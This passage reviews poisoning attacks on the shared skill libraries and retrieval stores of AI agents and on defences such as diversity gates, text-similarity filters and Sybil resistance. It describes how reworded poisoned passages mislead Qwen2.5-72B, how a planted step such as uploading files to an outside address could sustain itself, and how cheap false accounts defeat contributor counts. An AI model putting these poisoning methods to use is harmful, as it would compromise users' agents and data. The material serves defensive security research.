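Independent sources are usually more persuasive than one source that repeats itself, but there are exceptions. Bara connects the question to a philosophical literature on when agreement between witnesses or instruments is real corroboration. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider a scientist who doesn't know whether an instrument works. It is either fully reliable, with probability $r$, or gives random answers that are positive with probability $a$. The scientist can get a second positive result from the same instrument or from a different one. The different instrument gives more support only if

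$$1 - 2(1-r)(1-a) > 0$$

Suppose each instrument tests the hypothesis directly, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2. Two positive results from separate instruments raise the probability to about 84%, while two from the same instrument raise it to about 88%. A broken instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

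This exception is little help to someone defending a skill library, because an attacker's records support the planted lesson every time instead of supporting or contradicting it at random. In the formula, $a$ is then close to 1, and separate sources are always better, whatever the value of $r$. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) likewise found that independence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, though the advantage needs qualifying once sources can be partly independent. A gate is therefore right to look for independent sources, but it still needs a way to recognise them.

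### Wording as a clue to common origin

A system that doesn't record where its reports came from might try to infer this from their text, since copies often resemble each other. Bara tested this with 200 fictional companies. Four reports about a company came either from one memo or from four separate memos, and their explanations used either similar or different vocabulary. A program then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were, as a system for removing duplicates might.

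Using different vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Bara also tried every similarity threshold that would have changed the grouping. Each time, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

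The design made this outcome almost certain. To control the vocabulary, Bara replaced each explanation with a passage from a fixed set of templates that contained nothing specific to the memo, so the program had no trace of it to find. Real reports often repeat figures or phrases from their sources, which a program could use. The test also covers one small model, one kind of invented memo and one grouping method, so it doesn't show how often such programs fail in ordinary use. It is more informative about an attacker, who can choose the wording of every planted record.

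Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested such an attacker against a system that looks up passages and has a language model answer from them. For each question, they had a model write six differently worded passages of about 100 words that supported the same false answer. For comparison, they planted six nearly identical passages. A filter that flags passages with many words in common caught every group of near-identical passages and none of the reworded groups.

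A filter that compares meaning did better. At one setting, it caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. Lee and Kim emphasise that this false-alarm rate is nine times the rate at a stricter setting, but the stricter setting caught only 2.0% of the attacks. A 1.8% rate could be acceptable in a small skill library, but it would affect many honest passages in a collection of millions.

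Lee and Kim then tested the model Qwen2.5-72B on 500 questions, giving it the passages directly. Each question came with six false passages, two that supported the right answer, and two others.

| The model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's false answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
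| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

With reworded passages, the model gave the attacker's answer more than five times as often, but it was also right slightly more often. The near-identical passages still did a lot of harm, mostly by leading the model to decline to answer or to give some other answer. Varied wording therefore helps an attacker who wants one particular false answer, but it may not be necessary for causing confusion.

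The mixture of six false passages in ten also favoured the attack. When the retrieval system chose the passages, five older models gave the attacker's answer 14.6% to 21.7% of the time, compared with about 1% when nobody had planted false passages. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes a more deliberate version of the attack, in which each false passage has its own document style and an extra passage addresses the evidence against the false answer.

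Attackers can easily apply the method to skills. The planted records in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' experiments already differed in task and wording and shared only the harmful behaviour. The penalty for overlapping text in their pilot gate would probably stop an attacker who submitted the same record three times, but an attacker could avoid it by asking a language model to write each record afresh.

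### How a poisoned skill could support itself

Sessions from honest users may also share a root that none of them would think to report, namely the skill that their agents were following. Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe how this could let a poisoned skill produce its own support:

1. An attacker's three records lead the evolver to add a needless step to the spreadsheet skill.
2. Every user's agent receives the new skill and performs the step.
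3. Most tasks succeed, as they would have done anyway, and the sessions show the step followed by success.
4. In the next cycle, the evolver reads sessions from dozens of honest users that all contain the step.

These sessions would pass any check on their contributors, because the contributors are real, separate and honest people. The attacker could leave after the first night. Yet the sessions are almost no evidence that the step is useful, because they show only that tasks can succeed with it. If the step made tasks fail, the sessions would be evidence against it, so the loop keeps harmful steps that don't interfere with the work, such as sending a copy of the file elsewhere.

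Nobody has measured this loop in a skill system under attack. Zhang and colleagues limited SkillPoison to how a skill forms, and in Wu and colleagues' repeated rounds, the agents copied infected code directly. This loop would instead run through records of what agents did, so a record could support the step even if the agent that produced it never saw the attacker's text.

### Loops without an attacker

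The closest test concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a faulty stored rule shapes an agent's actions and the agent later relearns the fault from the record of those actions. Deleting the rule doesn't break the cycle, because the record remains.

In each of four comparisons, agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it did better than agents that stored the guidance they wrote. On simulated household tasks, the agents that discarded it scored 54.7% against 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout, and 96.0% against 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Across a wider set of nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that kept only raw records and wrote temporary guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that retrieved stored rules.

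These results are consistent with error reproduction, but stored rules might do worse because they fit later tasks poorly. Wang and colleagues' evidence for the cycle itself is only an association between suspect older rules and suspect newer ones. They classed rules as suspect partly by how tasks turned out when agents used them, so an unusually hard group of tasks might make both look suspect. Their design would also give limited protection from an attacker, because planted records would stay in the store and could shape the temporary guidance for each new task.

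Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a simpler loop in which an agent began with ten notes about one figure for an invented company, nine of them with a digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight notes picked at random, answered a question about the figure and saved its answer as a new note. The notes ended up mostly false in 173 of 220 runs, mostly true in 39 and in between in only eight. No attacker intervened after the start, and the agent wrote every later false note in good faith.

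They also tried a gate that admitted a new note only if it agreed with most of the stored ones. With this gate, every model ended with about 99.3% false notes, close to the highest share possible, because the gate kept out corrections. Marking where notes came from made no difference unless the mark was related to whether a note was true. Verified answers helped, and the same number helped more when the agent received them early than when they were spread over the run or saved for the end. For skills, this suggests checking a lesson before users receive it, since their sessions will already repeat it by the next cycle.

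The set-up was artificial because it used a single fact and a store that began almost entirely false, whereas a poisoned SkillClaw pool begins mostly clean. The result also depended on how the agent chose notes. Ranking them by similarity to the question changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by as much as 50 percentage points. The study still shows how a rule based on agreement can lock in an early error.

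### Ways to break the loop

Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest two untested remedies. The first is versioned lineage, a record of which version of a skill guided each session. If the agent already had an instruction to perform a step, the evolver shouldn't count that session as new evidence for the step. SkillClaw already lists the skills an agent used, so it would mainly need to add their versions. Wang and colleagues kept a similar list of the stored rules each agent had seen, which suggests that such records are feasible.

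A strict version of this rule would leave little evidence to count. Once every user has the new skill, almost every spreadsheet session comes from an agent that was following it. Support for a lesson would then stay at its level on the day of promotion, which is reasonable if failures can still count against it. The record would also miss some influence. A user who sees an agent perform the step might ask for it in a task where the skill isn't loaded, and that session would look independent.

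The other remedy is to remove only the instruction in question, run tasks, and see whether the results get worse. After the first cycle, SkillClaw's nightly test can't show whether the planted step does anything, because the old and new versions of the skill it compares both contain that step. Without the advice to recalculate formulas, cells would be left empty and tasks would fail. But removing an instruction to upload the file to an outside address would change nothing in the spreadsheet, and a maintainer could then ask why the instruction was there.

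*Honest Lying* (2026) compares how agents that write reflections on their failures perform with and without that memory. In some environments, the agents failed tasks with their memory that they could solve without it, because they kept acting on false explanations of earlier failures. The comparison can expose false reflections even if they look plausible.

If agents succeed at about half of their tasks, a tester would need nearly 400 tasks with the instruction and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate. Running the same tasks both ways would lower that number, but the tester would have to repeat the test for every instruction in the skill. The test could also miss the value of rare lessons, because an instruction that matters in one task out of twenty would seem useless in most trials.

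An attacker can also make a planted step necessary. For example, an attacker who runs an online service could block the agent from downloading data until it sends the service a file. A trial that skipped sending the file would fail, so comparing trials with and without that step would support keeping it.

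## False identities, in theory and in deployed systems

Honest contributors can unknowingly get a false record through a diversity gate, because they may all have read the same page. An attacker can also do this without them by opening several accounts and sending a matching record from each, which is called a Sybil attack. Computer scientists have studied Sybil attacks for more than twenty years, mostly in networks where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such networks keep copies of a file with several members so that no single dishonest member can destroy it, but this fails if one party secretly holds all the copies.

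### What Douceur proved

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered a network whose members know each other only through messages. Each member sees identities, such as accounts or cryptographic keys, but can't see how many separate parties control them. To find out, a member can ask an authority it trusts, test the identities itself, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four results about testing and vouching when there is no authority.

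A test shows that two identities belong to different parties only if one party couldn't pass it for both. For example, the tester might give each identity a hard puzzle and ten seconds to solve it. The weakest member the network wants to admit must be able to pass, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that member's resources can pass as $\rho$ members. The tests must also run at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and acquire any number of identities.

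Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer gets in once $q$ accepted members vouch for it, attackers who control $q$ identities can admit as many false ones as they like. Even an attacker with the resources of one ordinary member can gain false identities if the $|C|$ honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker can show a different identity to each group of $q$ members and obtain $|C|/q$ identities in all, or 30 if there are 300 honest members and ten must vouch.

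A network without an authority would therefore need members with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at once, and a rule requiring more vouchers than there are dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The result doesn't cover people who have met, because the model assumes members have no direct physical knowledge of one another.

How much this matters for a skill library depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A company that runs SkillClaw for its own staff can check identities against its personnel records, so an outsider would have to steal accounts. If a public library lets anyone with an e-mail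 address open an account, its operator knows little more about the contributors than the members of Douceur's system know about each other.

### Why reputation scores can fail

A system that can't tell how many people are behind its accounts might give each account a reputation and count only those with good ones. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation rule resists Sybil attacks. A rule is symmetric if a member's score depends only on the pattern of dealings or endorsements, not on who the members are. An attacker can open a false account for each real member and have these accounts deal with and endorse one another exactly as the real members do. The copy of the most respected member then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score.

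*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) recounts that Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric rules resist false identities. These rules measure trust outwards from particular members, and an attacker's copy of the network doesn't contain those members. One such rule treats past dealings as pipes, so if Alice has received 10 units of work from Bob, a pipe of capacity 10 runs from Alice to Bob. Alice's trust in a stranger is the largest flow that can reach the stranger from her. An attacker who has done 10 units of work for Alice can invent any number of accounts behind that pipe, but her trust in each of them can't exceed 10.

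This protects Alice when she is choosing one person to trust, but it doesn't protect a rule that counts people. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the maximum-flow rule satisfies Cheng and Friedman's definition and still lets an attacker gain without limit, because every false account can earn its own score. In the example, three false accounts behind the attacker's pipe can each score 10, so Alice gives 30 units of trust for 10 units of work. A diversity gate that required three contributors with a score of at least 10 would accept them.

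The same caution applies to *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for markets where agents buy services from one another. It calculates a buyer's trust in an unfamiliar provider as the maximum flow through other buyers who have paid the same providers. The score can't exceed

$$\beta = \sum_{p \in K(b)} w(b,p)$$

where $K(b)$ is the set of providers that buyer $b$ already knows and $w(b,p)$ is the amount the buyer has settled with provider $p$. An attacker can't change these amounts, so the limit holds however many accounts the attacker opens. But it holds for each provider separately, and several false ones could share the same route. A gate would need to calculate a single flow to all the supporters of a lesson together. Advogato, an older trust system that Prost describes, used a flow from a trusted starting point to limit the total number of false members it could admit.

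Another family of methods starts from members known to be honest and follows short random paths through a social network. According to Prost, these methods assume that honest members are well connected to one another and have few links to false accounts, and later research found that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat some of them. They would be hard to apply to SkillClaw, whose contributors have no recorded links to each other. The operator could instead trust contributors whose earlier lessons had held up, but new contributors would then have little influence, even those with a rare and correct fix.

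### Registrars, personhood and rewards

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (Levine, Shields and Margolin, 2006) reports that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. It requires an authority that gives each party exactly one identity, and in practice someone has to check this by hand or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. A public skill library that did all this would probably lose many casual contributors.

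Many systems implicitly rely on such an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, which made it depend on the bodies that allocate those addresses. A change to the address system, made for unrelated reasons, could have removed the protection. Likewise, a skill library that accepts logins from a large e-mail provider depends on how hard that provider makes it to open a second account.

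Proof of personhood replaces the registrar's paperwork with evidence that an identity belongs to one living human. At a "pseudonym party", for example, everyone attends in person at the same time and leaves with one anonymous credential each. This assumes that people attend only one party and don't sell or lend the credential afterwards. One person can also run many agents, so a skill library would have to count all of that person's agents as a single contributor. Even then, three real people could agree to submit the same planted lesson.

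A different approach removes the reward for cheating. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies systems that pay outside computers for accepted results and can't assume that most of those computers are honest. If attackers want the payment, submitting nonsense that the system rejects earns them nothing, and adding more false identities doesn't change the outcome the theory predicts. The result depends on the attacker caring about the payment. Someone who plants an instruction to send files to an outside address profits from the files and may not care whether the library pays for the lesson.

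### What one more identity costs

Most websites make accounts slightly expensive, for instance by requiring a phone number, rather than certifying identities or testing for personhood. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistake in how defenders estimate this expense. One phone number may serve several accounts, so an attacker can spread its cost across them.

If a resource costs $K$ and can support $m$ identities, and each identity has a further cost $c$ that nobody can share, then $g$ identities cost

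$$C_{\text{separate}}(g) = g(K+c), \qquad C_{\text{shared}}(g) = K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m} \right\rceil + gc$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A defender who assumes the left-hand cost can overestimate the attacker's expense by a factor of up to $m$.

Maleki and colleagues applied this to prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost \$0.14. A SIM card cost between \$0.14 and \$0.42, and they assumed it could verify five accounts, because 58% of the abusive accounts in that study were linked to phone numbers with five or more accounts. An e-mail address and a solved CAPTCHA together added \$0.0057 per account. Sixty accounts would cost \$8.74 with a separate code for each, but \$2.02 with the cheapest SIM cards and \$5.38 with the most expensive. Assuming a separate code for each account therefore overestimates the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.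 With code prices from 2024 and 2025, the factor is 1.18 to 4.32.

These are calculations from old prices and a guessed capacity, not measurements of what attackers pay. They fit one observation, that the cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for \$0.085 each, less than the \$0.1457 it cost to verify one account with its own code. Sellers must have shared numbers between accounts or found a cheaper way to verify them.

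The model also shows that an obvious response can backfire. For 60 accounts and the more expensive SIM cards, Maleki and colleagues calculated how each change would affect an attacker and an honest person who wants one account:

| Change | Extra cost to the attacker | Extra cost to the honest user | Separate estimate too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.62 |
| Codes cost \$0.01 more | \$0 | \$0.01 | 1.74 |
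| SIM cards cost \$0.01 more | \$0.12 | \$0 | 1.59 |
| Every account costs \$0.01 more | \$0.60 | \$0.01 | 1.56 |
| At most three accounts per number | \$3.36 | \$0 | 1.00 |

More expensive verification codes harm only honest users, because the attacker is buying SIM cards. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works best, although it inconveniences families and others who legitimately share a number.

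Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, limits how many relays (the volunteer computers that carry its traffic) can share an internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight, partly because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays that help people find hidden websites would then need 118 addresses instead of 469. This made the attack 8% to 72% cheaper, depending on how the price of an address compared with the cost of running a relay. There is no evidence that anyone took advantage of this. By that August the number of honest relays had also grown by about half, which would cancel the saving if addresses were cheap but not if they were expensive.

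For a diversity gate, the full price of the accounts matters more than the discount from sharing resources between them. Three accounts cost \$0.44 at the study's prices even if the attacker shares nothing. If a poisoned skill were worth \$1,000 to an attacker, each account would have to cost more than \$333 to make the attack unprofitable. Few people would pay that much to contribute spreadsheet tips.

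### Limiting the influence of each identity

Since a platform can't easily make identities hard to obtain, it could give each new one almost no power. In *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a community of agents votes on what to add to a shared knowledge base. Each vote is weighted by the agent's record, and newcomers have the minimum weight, $w_{\min}$. By Johnson's lemma, an attacker with $m$ false identities gains at most an amount proportional to $m \cdot w_{\min}$. To gain more, the attacker would have to build a separate reputation for each identity with contributions that honest reviewers accept, or win endorsements from members the system already trusts.

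The limit applies to each identity, so the total still grows with the number of identities. If a newcomer's vote counted for 0.05 and a trusted agent's for 1, 200 newcomers would match ten trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that creating agent identities costs almost nothing, and that an attacker can use a program to start thousands of them, which together could outweigh the legitimate members. The waiting period for newcomers does little to stop a patient attacker. Johnson recommends limiting how fast identities can appear, imposing registration costs on whoever operates the agents, and detecting suspicious behaviour. All of these bring back the registrar or the price that reputation was meant to replace.

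The protocol's rules are somewhat stricter than the lemma, because newcomers cannot review other agents' contributions. An attacker's accounts would first need to build a good record, but this may not take much effort, because a language model can easily write honest, useful contributions.

Johnson and Prost also disagree about EigenTrust, the method the protocol uses to spread trust from approved members. Johnson treats it as Sybil-proof, whereas Prost lists it as limited by its approved members but not Sybil-proof. Prost's classification seems closer to the strict definition. EigenTrust resembles PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, and Stannat and colleagues report that an attacker can exploit a personalised version of PageRank with one false account and two links. Johnson's weaker claim, that false accounts can't create trust from nothing, may still be right.

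Johnson's simulation doesn't test false identities, because none of its 100 agents, which were of seven types, could open a second account. The full protocol was right about 82.6% of the items it accepted, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote, and the advantage grew when there were more hostile agents. Part of the argument is circular, as Johnson admits. An agent gains reputation by voting with the weighted majority, so the system rewards honest agents only while they hold that majority. If false identities gained the majority, honest voters would lose reputation.

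### Three records from three accounts

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried their pilot diversity gate only on poisoned candidates from a single cluster. Consider instead an attacker who sends three records, usually enough to poison SkillClaw's spreadsheet skill, from three accounts. Under the published rules, the result would be:

| Rule | Three records from three accounts |
|---|---|
| At least three users | Met |
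| No one party supplies most of the support | Met, because each account appears to supply a third |
| At least three clusters | Met unless the system links the accounts |
| Little overlap in wording | Met if the records are worded differently |

Judging by the published rules, all the protection therefore depends on detecting clusters and comparing text, though nobody appears to have tested this.

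Text comparison is the weaker of these protections, because an attacker can choose wording that hides a common origin. Protection therefore depends mainly on detecting clusters, which the pilot took as given. A real system would have to look for clues such as a shared phone number, address or device. Maleki and colleagues note that sharing makes false accounts cheap but can also reveal them. That helps against an attacker with thousands of accounts, who saves a lot of money by sharing. An attacker with three accounts would save at most about 28 cents at 2014 prices, and could easily avoid sharing.

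Linking accounts too readily would also harm honest users. People in the same office often share an internet address, and if the system treated them as one cluster, their separate discoveries would count only once. *Trust Without Trusting* proposes finding clusters from the record of who has endorsed whom, which is harder to fake than a declared affiliation. That record can show that accounts are connected, but three accounts with no recorded connection might still belong to one careful person.

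Prost studies systems that judge each contributor by the lowest of several signals, so that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. In its model, either some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, or the gain from cheating has a limit that depends on how uneven the cheater's honest scores are. The best protection comes from signals that conflict, so that improving one damages another. In the pilot gate, the user count and the dominance rule don't conflict, because opening another account helps an attacker satisfy both.

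Raising the number of required users would harm honest contributors more than the attacker. The table below uses the 2014 account prices with no sharing. As in the earlier illustration, it assumes 27 honest users, each with an independent chance of meeting the problem that a true lesson solves.

| Users required | Cost of that many accounts | Chance that a lesson passes if each user has a 5% chance of meeting it | Chance that it passes if each has a 20% chance |
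|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | \$0.44 | 15% | 93% |
| 5 | \$0.73 | 1% | 65% |
| 10 | \$1.46 | less than 0.01% | 3% |

Requiring ten users instead of three would cost the attacker about a dollar more and would prevent most honest learning in a group of this size. Accounts on some services might cost more than these, but only a vastly higher price would change the comparison.

### Contributors who look alike

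Before anyone had built a skill library, researchers tried to detect false identities by their similarity. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls many false participants can push the model towards behaviour of their choosing. In 2018 Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh proposed a defence called FoolsGold, in which the server reduces the influence of participants whose changes over time point in similar directions.

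FoolsGold assumes that one attacker's identities send similar changes because they share a goal, while honest participants' changes vary with their data. Its advantage was that the server didn't need to know the number of attackers. It worked well against groups of false participants that all pursued the attack in the same way.

In 2020 Chulin Xie and colleagues published a distributed backdoor attack that got past FoolsGold. Each false participant worked on a different part of the planted behaviour, so their changes looked less alike. FoolsGold could also reduce the influence of honest participants, since two hospitals with similar patients might send similar changes. And because it looked for similarity between participants, it could miss a single attacker with one identity.

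The pilot gate's penalty for overlapping text relies on much the same assumption, which is less well supported in a skill library. Federated learning produces long lists of numbers that an attacker can't vary freely without weakening the attack. A written record can be heavily reworded without changing its instruction. Honest users who find the same fix may also describe it in similar words, especially if the same language model writes their records.

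### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and within days reported about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and reported that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. An owner with that many agents could satisfy a three-agent rule alone.

The number of agents per owner probably varied widely around the average. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said his agent had registered 500,000 accounts, because nothing limited how fast one person could create them. Most other owners may have had one agent or a few. Running many agents was not in itself an attack, since the site didn't forbid it.

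Moltbook is good evidence that agent accounts can be nearly free to create on a real platform, as Johnson assumes, but it provides no evidence about how well a gate that counts owners would work. The site asked people to claim their agents through an account on X, so its database linked agents to owners, and it in effect relied on X to establish who those owners were. Counting owners instead of agents would have reduced the apparent number of participants by almost 99%. But an attacker who knew that the gate counted owners could open more accounts on X, and some of the 17,000 owner accounts may already have belonged to the same person.

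### Community Notes and agreement across camps

X's Community Notes is probably the best-known large system that requires diverse support before it publishes something. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes for helpfulness. A note needs support from raters who usually disagree with each other, so a majority alone is not enough.

In its basic form, the system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

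$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ measures how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the system infers from past ratings. If a user likes a note because they share its politics, the term $f_u f_n$ accounts for the rating. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal to people of all viewpoints, and X shows the note when $i_n$ is high enough. A thousand false accounts with the same opinions would therefore count for much less than a thousand votes.

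A diversity gate counts users, but Community Notes infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so an attacker needs accounts with believable histories on both sides. X also requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. As Prost notes, the platform controls the accounts, so Community Notes has the kind of central authority that Douceur's result requires, though a rather weak one because it relies on phone verification.

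Coordinated raters can still interfere. *Wired* reported in 2023 that some contributors were organising their ratings in private groups. In a 2025 paper, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues tested the published algorithm with simulated raters and notes. They found that 5% to 20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. The algorithm also suppressed many helpful notes when nobody was attacking it, much as a diversity gate rejects true lessons that few sources support.

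The raters were simulated, so the study can't show how often this happens on X. It also concerns suppressing notes, whereas poisoning a skill means getting something false accepted. That should be harder under a rule that requires agreement between camps, because the attacker needs support from every camp, while one camp is enough to block a note.

A skill library would have trouble copying the method. Politics divides X's raters into camps that the system can detect, but spreadsheet users have no obvious camps. SkillClaw's contributors also submit sessions instead of rating each other's lessons. If a library did introduce ratings, an attacker who had already planted an instruction could also use false accounts to vote down the lesson that told agents to remove it.
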